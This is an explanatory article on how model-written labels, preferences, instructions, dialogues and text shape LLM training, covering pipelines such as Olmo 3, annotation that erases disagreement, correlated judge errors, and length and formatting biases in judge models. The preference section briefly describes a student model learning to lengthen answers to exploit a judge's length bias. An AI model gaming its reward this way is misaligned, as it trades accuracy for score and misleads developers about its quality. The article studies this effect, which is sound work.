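# How labels, preferences, instructions, dialogues and text written by language models affect one another in training

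## Five kinds of model-written data and how a training pipeline uses them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). By generating one token at a time, it can write prose, answer questions, classify documents and grade other models' answers. Developers now use existing LLMs to make much of the data they train new ones on. This is called generated or synthetic data, as opposed to data that people wrote or labelled.

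Model-written data is appealing largely because it costs a fraction of what people charge to label or write. According to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, its most common use is distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. These outputs have largely replaced human-written answers for teaching models to follow instructions. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) call the result an "artificial data ecosystem", a set of models and datasets in which the outputs of some models become the training data of others. A flaw in one model's output can then reappear in the next model's, and tracing it requires knowing what kinds of data models produce and where each enters training.

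### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, using trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. This data can include documents that models wrote or rewrote for training, as well as machine-written pages that a web crawler happens to collect. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses a smaller and more select mixture of data.

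In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. This turns a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks. Other models can write the prompts, the answers or whole conversations.

The next stage trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt with the better one marked. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model that can score any answer, then use reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the main model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Where a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic or code, developers often use the result of that check as the score.

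The last stage is evaluation. Some tests have an answer key, but for open tasks, such as writing a letter, developers often have another LLM score the output. Evaluation doesn't change the model itself, but developers use the results to choose between datasets and between model versions, so scoring errors can still affect the next model.

Three roles recur throughout: the generator writes the data, the student trains on it, and the judge scores outputs. One model can play more than one role.

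### The five kinds

Das and colleagues arranged generated data by how tightly the task constrains what the model can write. Task labels are the most constrained, because the model picks one option from a fixed list. In one of their examples, the task was to rate how widely people believe that racism is wrong, on a five-point scale. The human label was that people occasionally believe this, and the model's label was that the belief is common. Labels have no training stage of their own. Developers use them to train classifiers and to choose which documents or prompts to keep in a dataset at any stage.

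A preference is almost as constrained, since the model only names the better of two texts, but the choice takes judgment. In one example, a person and a model chose which of two sentences sounded more negative. One sentence expressed a customer's disappointment at a $24 bill, and the other warned against trying a certain curry. The person chose the warning and the model chose the bill. Manning's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, and model preferences the reverse. Collecting more judgments reduces noise but not bias, because the same judge makes the same mistake each time.

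The next kind is instructions, the tasks that student models learn to carry out. In one example from the Self-Instruct dataset, an LLM wrote an instruction to put verbs into the past tense, an input sentence ("I am a programmer") and the answer.

Simulated dialogues give the model even more freedom, because it writes both sides of the exchange. In one example, a "math expert" and an "AI assistant" try to make 24 from the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1. The assistant's first formula equals 36, and the expert rejects it. The revised formula reaches 24 only by using a 4 that is not in the puzzle.

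Free text, such as answers, stories, social media posts and encyclopaedia-style articles, is the least constrained kind of model-written data. In one pair of answers to a question about credit cards and debt, the human described a trick of paying off the card just before the statement closes, while the model opened with general advice and a definition. Free text for pretraining varies in how much of it a model contributed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on a model from the Russian company Yandex, distinguishes natural data from semi-synthetic data (augmented web pages, or new solutions to existing problems) and fully synthetic data, where a model produces both the task and the solution from scratch.

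Das and colleagues first compared each kind of generated data with its human counterpart. Depending on the kind, they compared distributions, counted how often a label flipped between the human and machine versions, computed correlations, or had people read the output. Differences found at this step are first-order effects. The researchers then trained models on the generated data and on human data and compared the outcomes. Differences found at this second step are second-order effects. For simulated dialogues, they carried out only the first step.

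The distinction is useful because a first-order effect can occur without a second-order one. If a developer notices a verbal tic in generated data and deletes it, for example, the tic has no second-order consequence. The study's numbers are dated, since they come from models and datasets of 2022 and 2023. The study is also broad rather than deep, and preliminary by its own description.

### One prompt through a pipeline

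The kinds of data can feed one another. Suppose a developer wants to train a student model to write good letters. A generator model receives a few sample instructions and produces a new one, "Write to a landlord about a boiler that has failed twice this month." If the samples came from an older generated dataset, then model-written instructions were used to generate the new one.

A second model takes the new instruction as input and labels it as correspondence, easy and harmless. A script keeps the instruction because of those labels. Three other models each take the instruction as input and write the letter, which is free text. A judge reads the three letters and ranks them, producing a preference based on free text.

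The student then trains on the winning letter, so the judge's preference determines which text the student learns to imitate. If the judge favors long letters, the student learns to write longer letters as well as to copy the phrasing of whichever model won. If the developer also trains on preferences, the winner and a loser form a pair, and the same bias affects training a second time.

To test the student, the developer gives it a new instruction and has a judge compare its letter with one from a reference model. The student's free text becomes the input to another preference, this time used as a measurement. If the developer uses the same judge that ranked the training letters, long letters do well again and the student appears to have improved.

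The winning letter can also become the opening of a simulated dialogue, in which a model plays a tenant who asks for a firmer tone. If users post the student's letters online, a crawler can collect them as pretraining text for a later model. People may have contributed only the sample instructions to this whole chain.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Few developers document their data well enough for an outsider to find these steps in a real model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The table shows the steps for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering.

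| Stage | Amount of data | Generated part |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | No source marked as synthetic |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | About 57.5 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 16% in documents with inserted generated tasks; another 66% drawn from the midtraining mixture |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | Practically all answers, and some of the prompts |
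| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | Both answers in each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | A judge's scores for about 21,000 chat prompts; programs check the rest |

The first row understates how much language models influenced the pretraining data. Three quarters of the tokens come from a web crawl that runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and a table of sources cannot show how many of those pages models wrote. Model-written text also influenced which human-written pages were used. The developers trained a classifier to score web pages for quality, and its examples of good text included OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, two collections of largely model-written conversations. They discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best up to seven times.

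The midtraining figure is the total of the sources that the developers marked as synthetic. It slightly overstates the amount of model-written text because it includes 5 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of older datasets turned into instructions with templates that people wrote. The rest is mostly mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs made from web pages, and reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before an answer. For the long-context stage, OLMo 2, the previous generation, wrote the exercises that the developers inserted into scientific papers.

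People wrote many of the prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, including about 76,000 from real conversations with chatbots. The answers came mainly from two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, with up to 16 different answers per prompt. Some answers carried traits of the models that generated them, so the developers had to filter out reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values, and responses that mentioned other companies' models.

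No judge ranked the answers in the preference pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer to every prompt and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model would reliably write better answers. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter development version, further fine-tuning the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer those same answers over the weaker ones raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. The effect of a generated text therefore depends on how the pipeline uses it.

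Reinforcement learning again uses a model as a judge for general chat, where no program can check the answers. By default the judge is Qwen3 32B, the model that wrote the preferred answers one stage earlier. The student writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training signal for each answer is its score minus the group's average. Equal generosity to every answer therefore has no effect, but a judge's preference for a certain style does, whether or not the style is good. Ettinger and colleagues did not test how much it mattered that the same model wrote the preferred answers and judged the student's. The evaluation that follows also uses a judge for one test, AlpacaEval, alongside many tests whose answers a program can check.

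A newer family of open models uses generated text from the first stage of training, pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the six models and the pipelines that generated roughly 10 trillion tokens for their pretraining. Four of the six trained on 22 trillion tokens in all. Humans wrote less than the remaining 12 trillion or so, because the team also used public web datasets that are about three quarters machine rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs.

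Every kind of model-written data except preferences appears in this corpus or in its preparation. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 259 million programming tasks, as well as solutions. Two copies of it generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues. One played a student who saw only the problem, and the other played a teacher who also had the answer but was not supposed to reveal it. Classifiers labelled the web pages by quality and topic.

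The team trained on most of this output without checking it. It did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. The team argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so the few bad tokens behave like ordinary mislabelled examples. That is plausible for errors that vary between documents, but less so for an error that the generator makes consistently, since more documents only repeat it.

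When pretraining already includes instructions and worked answers, the boundary between it and later stages blurs. *It's All Training* (2026) removes this boundary and presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus that covers all of training in a single stage. SYNTH still depends on human writing, since its seed was about 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

### Quality and diversity

Developers want two things from generated data. Quality means that each item is correct and fits its task. Diversity means that the items together spread over many topics, opinions and styles. The effective number puts a figure on the second. Sort a batch into kinds, write p₁, p₂ and so on for the share of each kind, and compute the Shannon entropy

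H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The effective number is exp(H). It says how many equally common kinds would be equally diverse.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 short stories, 250 in each of four genres. Each genre's share is 0.25, H equals ln 4, and the effective number is 4. A judge keeps the 300 stories with the highest scores, of which 210 are mysteries and 30 come from each of the other genres. The shares are now 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. H is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.94, and the effective number is exp(0.94), or about 2.56. The average score has risen and all four genres are still present, but diversity, as measured by the effective number, has fallen by more than a third.

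A batch can score high on quality but low on diversity because quality is a property of each item, while diversity depends on the whole batch. A judge that scores one story at a time can't detect that it has approved 200 similar ones. In the extreme case, a thousand copies of one faultless answer would each get the top quality score, but the effective number of distinct answers would be 1.

For the tutoring dialogues, the K2 Team wanted its hardest mathematics problems, and it judged difficulty by the length of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions. Of the 8.1 million problems selected, 4.5 million asked whether a large number was prime. Questions about primes and prime factors made up only 4% of the full collection, but their solutions are very long. The team removed every problem that mentioned primes or composites and kept 3.6 million.

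The effective number also depends on what one counts. To keep its programming tasks varied, the team seeded each one with a programming concept, a snippet of real code and random settings such as difficulty and field of application. Concepts and settings alone allow about 66 billion combinations. Two tasks about the same concept shared, on average, only 1% of their five-token sequences. Yet 73% of the tasks ended with "Good luck!", so counting closing lines would have shown far less diversity than counting concepts. The team deleted the phrase and, as a broader check, measured how well the text compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. By this measure, text from an early version of one pipeline was too repetitive, but text from a later version, which used retrieved documents and more varied prompts, came close to natural web text.

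Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested whether diversity in generated data helps a student model during fine-tuning. The two tasks were answering questions about long narratives and completing five-sentence stories, and for each they built seven generated datasets, from least to most diverse. For the questions, they lowered diversity by replacing some of the generated questions with paraphrases of a single one. For the stories, they varied the number of topics given to the generator. They measured diversity as the number of distinct five-token sequences divided by the total number of five-token sequences. They trained three models, with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on each dataset and measured loss on held-out human examples, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the human text.

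More diverse generated data lowered the loss on both tasks, but human data did better every time. For the stories, this held even when the generated sets were more diverse than the human one. The paper attributes this to distribution shift, as the generated stories differed from the human ones in length and content. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, used to measure the distance between generated and human data, was about 0.01 or less for the questions and between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories.

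Mixing human and generated data gave less consistent results. With the dataset size fixed, replacing even 10% of the human examples with generated ones raised the loss. Adding generated questions to a set of only about 2,200 human ones helped, but the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once generated questions made up about 80% of the total. That model also did better with less diverse additions. Adding generated stories hurt performance. When the question task was repeated with datasets of different sizes, the smallest model did worse as diversity rose, while the middle-sized one improved and then declined. The paper therefore advises only that moderately diverse generated data helps when human data is scarce and the generated data resembles it.

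The shift away from human stories may explain why all the generated sets gave higher loss than human data, but it cannot explain their order, because the most diverse sets were the furthest from the human stories and still gave the lowest loss among the generated sets. The test also favours human data, because its examples come from the same collections as the human training examples. A student that writes good stories in another manner would score badly. Five-token sequences measure diversity of wording, so a thousand differently phrased defences of one opinion would count as diverse. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave open what happens to a student when the range of opinions in its data narrows.

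## Labels: how machine annotation removes disagreement

Language models took over much of the labelling because they did it cheaply and consistently. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. ChatGPT's labels also agreed with one another more often than those of crowd workers or trained annotators did. This consistency is a strength when a question has one right answer, but when a question divides people, it can mean that the dissenting answers are missing.

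### How a model labels text

The developer gives the model a text, a numbered list of labels and an instruction to pick one. Das and colleagues' prompt also told the model to act as a Mechanical Turk worker with the opinions of a random member of a diverse population. The prompt ended with an opening bracket, so the natural next token was the number of a label.

Datasets labeled by people often have three to five annotators per item. To imitate this, researchers query several models, or query one model several times with different sampling settings. One such setting, temperature, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the model picks the first label 70% of the time at temperature 1, but about 94% of the time at temperature 0.3. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens by keeping only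 the most probable ones, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least p. Both settings change how much of the model's own uncertainty appears in its output, but neither adds anyone else's opinion.

Running an LLM over trillions of tokens would cost too much, so developers often have it label only a sample. They then train a smaller classifier to predict those labels from the text, and run it over the rest. If they use the classifier to filter training data, a consistent error in the LLM's labels can affect the whole corpus.

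### What Das and colleagues found

Das and colleagues chose four datasets on subjective questions, with 8,082 items and separate labels from each human annotator. Annotators judged how widely people hold a moral view (Social Chemistry), how positive a text is (Sentiment), how offensive a post is (SBIC) or whether a post is hateful (the Gab Hate Corpus). Five models also labelled the items: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and the open models Llama 2, Vicuna, Koala and Baize. Each model used five combinations of temperature and top-p.

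On all four datasets, ChatGPT matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often. This is partly because a single label cannot match both sides of a split. ChatGPT's repeated labels for the same item are better evidence that disagreement is lost, because they varied less than people's labels did. For a tweet whose author jokes about being old at 22, four people chose 1, 2, 4 and 4 on the sentiment scale, while ChatGPT chose 1 all five times.

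The settings contributed to this uniformity. When there are only three labels, as in SBIC, the most likely one has a probability of at least a third, so a top-p of 0.25 removes the other two. Two of the five settings used that value, so they would almost always give the same answer.

The models also made errors unrelated to siding with the majority. In SBIC, they often labeled text "very offensive" that people had labeled "not offensive". Three people gave ratings of 0, 1 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 2, to a remark that life is hard enough without being gay. The model rated it 2 every time.

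The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on the machine labels to look for second-order effects. Its predictions favoured the most common label even more than the training data did. Machine labelling is not the only cause, because a classifier that outputs the most likely label tends to exaggerate any skew, whether people or models wrote the labels. The machine labels were more skewed than the human ones in SBIC, where the most common label was 4.06 times as frequent as the next in the machine data and 1.64 times in the human data. They were less skewed in the Gab Hate Corpus, where the ratio was 1.67 for the machine labels and 6.72 for the human ones. Across the datasets, machine labelling reduced disagreement on individual items more consistently than it skewed the overall label counts.

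### A worked example

Suppose 70 of 100 people label a post acceptable and 30 label it offensive. The entropy H is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61, and the effective number of opinions is exp(0.61), or about 1.84. If a model always gives the majority label, the effective number is 1, however many times the developer queries it.

Now train one classifier on the human labels and another on the model's. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to "acceptable", its average loss on the human labels is

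−(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. On the model's labels the loss is −ln q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. The second student never learns that anyone objected. A developer who wants to drop every post that at least a quarter of readers would find offensive can set that threshold on the first classifier, but it would be useless on the second.

Human labels can preserve disagreement even with one label per item. If 1,000 different people each label one of 1,000 similar posts, about 300 posts get the label "offensive", and a classifier again learns a probability near 0.7 for "not offensive". Developers can also remove this information by reducing several human labels per item to a majority vote before training.

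### Errors that models share

Taking a vote among several models corrects random errors. If nine labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families answered short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth as

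k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. (This is a different measure from the entropy-based effective number.) On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across the three datasets.

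Raising the temperature or rewording the prompt did not make the models' errors more independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, since the answer key was a majority view. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. The more worrying finding is that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

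*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides newer evidence for this. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model chose the right answer.

The overlap is far from complete, so the choice of labelling model can still change a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed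 effects were more common than false ones. A researcher who picked a convenient model and prompt could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often machine labels led to wrong conclusions. Even when experts agree on the labels, the conclusions can be wrong if the model's errors differ between the groups that the researcher compares.

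### Human labels that a machine may have written

People paid to label text can use a language model to do it, which can make their labels a less reliable check on machine labels. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They were unsure whether this would hold for tasks less suited to language models.

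Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The 49 may not all be separate people, because about 41% of them had closely related internet addresses. The researchers also could not be certain who had used a model. Across the survey, suspected machine answers were longer and more alike in meaning than the others.

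These rates may overstate the problem for labels, since picking a label takes only a click. Suspected model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly less often than others (67.4% against 90.9%), although every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants pasted in chatbot text for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. Labels from such workers would contain noise rather than a model's bias.

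Some machine text enters human datasets. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen machine-written responses, and about one in seven of those 44 kept those responses and treated them like any others. Commercial developers have the same problem. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed prompts and helped train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools.

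### When labels train the next labeller

One model's labels can train the next labeller if they pass as human labels or a developer deliberately reuses them. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, October 2026) examines how this affects variable screening, a step before the final model. Screening ranks the available variables by how strongly each is related to the label and keeps only the top ones. With labels produced this way, it ranks variables by their relation to the latest model's output instead of to the real outcome. In screening collapse, it discards variables that it would have kept with real labels.

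The theory uses a statistical model in which each labeller trains on r examples described by p variables, with r smaller than p. If the variables are uncorrelated, the average signal that separates relevant variables from irrelevant ones is multiplied by r/p each generation. With half as many examples as variables, about 3% of the signal remains after five generations. Without noise in the generated labels, the selection of variables eventually becomes random. If three of 1,000 variables matter and screening keeps 100, random selection has about a one in a thousand chance of keeping all three. The final model cannot use a discarded variable, however well the developer trains it.

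Zhang and Chen also tested three screening methods on a dataset with 4,088 gene-expression measurements for each of 71 samples. Over the generations, the selected variables drifted away from those that real labels would have picked. Prediction error rose even when the final model trained on real labels, so the selection itself caused the damage. Using real labels for half of the examples helped. Keeping all earlier data instead of replacing it helped more with two of the screening methods, but was less stable with the third. A simple statistical model produced the labels, so the result doesn't show whether LLM labels would cause the same failure, or how quickly.

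### Preserving disagreement and checking the labels

One remedy is to store the share of annotators who chose each label instead of only the winning label. When human shares are unavailable, a model can estimate them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. In 95% of matched comparisons, asking a model what share of people would choose a label predicted which items people disagreed on better than drawing ten answers from it and counting them.

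On four of the five datasets, small classifiers trained on the share of human annotators who chose each label predicted disagreement better than the best LLM did. For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for the better classifier and 0.46 for the best LLM. But on helpfulness, the classifiers' predictions were almost unrelated to the actual disagreement. Training these classifiers also takes thousands of items with several human labels each, which few projects have.

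LLMs were of little use for estimating how annotators split on the most contested items, where between a third and a half had chosen the minority label. Even the best LLM estimates were off by 16 to 18 percentage points on average, while a constant guess of 50% would never be off by more than 17. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers generally did worse on these items than ordinary chat models. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models tended to reason as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way.

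The other remedy is to have people label a sample. In the social science tests, Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and machine labels without a correction. Statistical corrections use the human sample to estimate the model's bias and adjust for it. They brought false positives down to the intended rate, but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels alone led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

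A human-labelled sample therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Agreement between models can't replace that sample, since Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine models agreed. The sample also needs labels from several people for each item to show the disagreement that machine annotation removes, because a single majority label omits it too.

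## Preference judgments: how a judge model's habits become a training signal

Training on a preference pair pushes the student towards one answer and away from the other. If the judge has a habit, such as favouring long answers, the student shifts towards the kind of answer the judge favours, even when the habit determines only a few verdicts in a hundred.

### From a verdict to a reward

The developer has one or more models write two answers to the same prompt. A judge model then receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction to reply "A" or "B". Careful developers run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie or drop the pair if the judge picks a different answer the second time. Each remaining pair has a chosen answer and a rejected one.

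To turn these pairs into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a number r, the reward, and assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a language model that outputs the reward r instead of the next token, and it is trained to minimise the average of −ln P(chosen beats rejected).

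Suppose a judge compares many pairs of equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, and picks the longer one 55% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Suppose also that, when two answers are equally long, the judge picks the one without a factual error 65% of the time. The answer without the error then scores higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If the reward keeps rising with length at the same rate, about 310 words of padding offset the error.

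Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the reward. Adding words is easier than getting facts right, so the student can learn to lengthen every answer. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and a real reward may level off for very long answers. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

DPO uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It replaces r with β ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the student now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant, often 0.1. For the longer answer to lead by 0.2 when β is 0.1, training has to multiply the ratio of its probability to the shorter answer's by about seven.

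In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained without a judge. The second model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer always came from the larger of two generators, a method later used for Olmo 3. GPT-4o's bias towards length probably caused the difference, although the paper did not test this directly.

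Even without a judge, the student can learn differences in length or style between two generators' answers instead of learning quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length or style can differ so consistently that a simple classifier can tell the two generators' answers apart.

People favour longer answers too. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), these are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, and training amplifies even a slight skew. Balancing the lengths in the data weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward model less accurate. Failures more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

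### Human and machine preferences compared

Das and colleagues tested whether machine preferences follow simple cues more closely than human preferences do. For their first dataset, P2C, people and GPT-3 judged which sentence in each of 5,000 pairs was more positive or more negative. The researchers then scored the emotional words in each sentence to determine which sentence a judge would choose based on those words alone. GPT-3's choices correlated with these word-based choices, but people's did not. The gap was widest in the 10% of pairs whose word scores differed most, and negligible in the 10% whose scores differed least.

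The second dataset, CoBBLEr, has 50 factual questions with reference answers. Here the cue was entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from another. A classifier scored the entailment between each answer and the reference. Preferences correlated very weakly with this cue, at 0.07 for GPT-4, 0.06 for ChatGPT and 0.03 for people. The correlations for the two models were higher for the pairs with the largest differences in entailment.

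Following a simple cue isn't always a mistake. One question asked whether Helen Keller ever read a novel by J. K. Rowling. One answer said that Keller died in 1968 and the first novel came out in 1997. The other said that Keller couldn't have read one because she was deaf and blind. Both machine judges chose the answer with the dates, which matched the reference, while the human choice was the other answer. Keller read braille, so the machines arguably chose better. The experiment measured how the machines' choices differed from people's, and a difference isn't necessarily an error.

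Das and colleagues looked for second-order effects by training RoBERTa as a reward model on each set of preferences. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out preferences of both kinds.

| Training preferences | P2C, human test | P2C, machine test | CoBBLEr, human test | CoBBLEr, machine test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Machine | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

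On human test data, RoBERTa scored 15 percentage points lower on P2C and 11 lower on CoBBLEr when trained on machine preferences instead of human ones. P2C includes ties, so guessing among its three options would score about 0.33. The machine-trained model did little better, which means it learned almost nothing about what people preferred. Machine preferences were easier to learn than human ones on P2C (0.66 against 0.49), but not on CoBBLEr (0.75 against 0.80). RoBERTa is far smaller than today's reward models, so the direction of these results is more informative than the exact numbers.

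### Position, length and formatting

The order in which a judge model sees two answers can change which one it prefers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers to 194 prompts. Each family is a line of related models from one developer (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. In 55.4% of pairs, the winner changed when the order did.

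Gemma's verdicts reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which is too often to be explained by indecision alone. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would reverse its verdicts at the same rate as Gemma.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. That test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so it gives little evidence about how order affects a choice between different answers.

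Position bias does limited harm in training if the developer randomises the order in which the judge sees the answers. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so the bias then adds noise to its training data but doesn't favour any kind of answer. The harm is greater when the order follows a pattern. For example, if the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, and one generator's answers always do, the student learns to write like that generator.

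Shuffling the order of the answers does not cancel a judge's bias toward length or formatting, because both are part of the answer itself. Soumik built pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the shorter or plain one.

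For markdown, the score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. For length, it ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter answer. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. This suggests that ease of reading alone may not explain the models' preference for markdown.

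Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested whether a student model picks up such errors from a judge. They used LLMBar, a benchmark with pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. The verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, which is below chance. They then used DPO to train copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on differently labelled versions of the same pairs. On 80 held-out pairs, the copy trained on a judge's verdicts matched the human labels 46.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the copy trained on human labels.

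A third copy reached 78.7%. Its labels came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's internal activations. This suggests the judge's network contained useful information that its verdict did not reflect. However, part of the probe's success came from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would be right 80% of the time on this benchmark. Across the 50 judges, the probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6% once the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

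The damage was much smaller on RewardBench 2 than on LLMBar, which is designed to be a worst case. In one comparison on RewardBench 2, the student trained on verdicts scored 90.6%, while the one trained on human labels scored 96.0%.

### What judges reward

Judges also differ from people in how much they value features that both consider good. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions, all with citations. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the difference in reward depends on features such as length and the number of citations. The fitted weights measure how much each feature affects the verdict.

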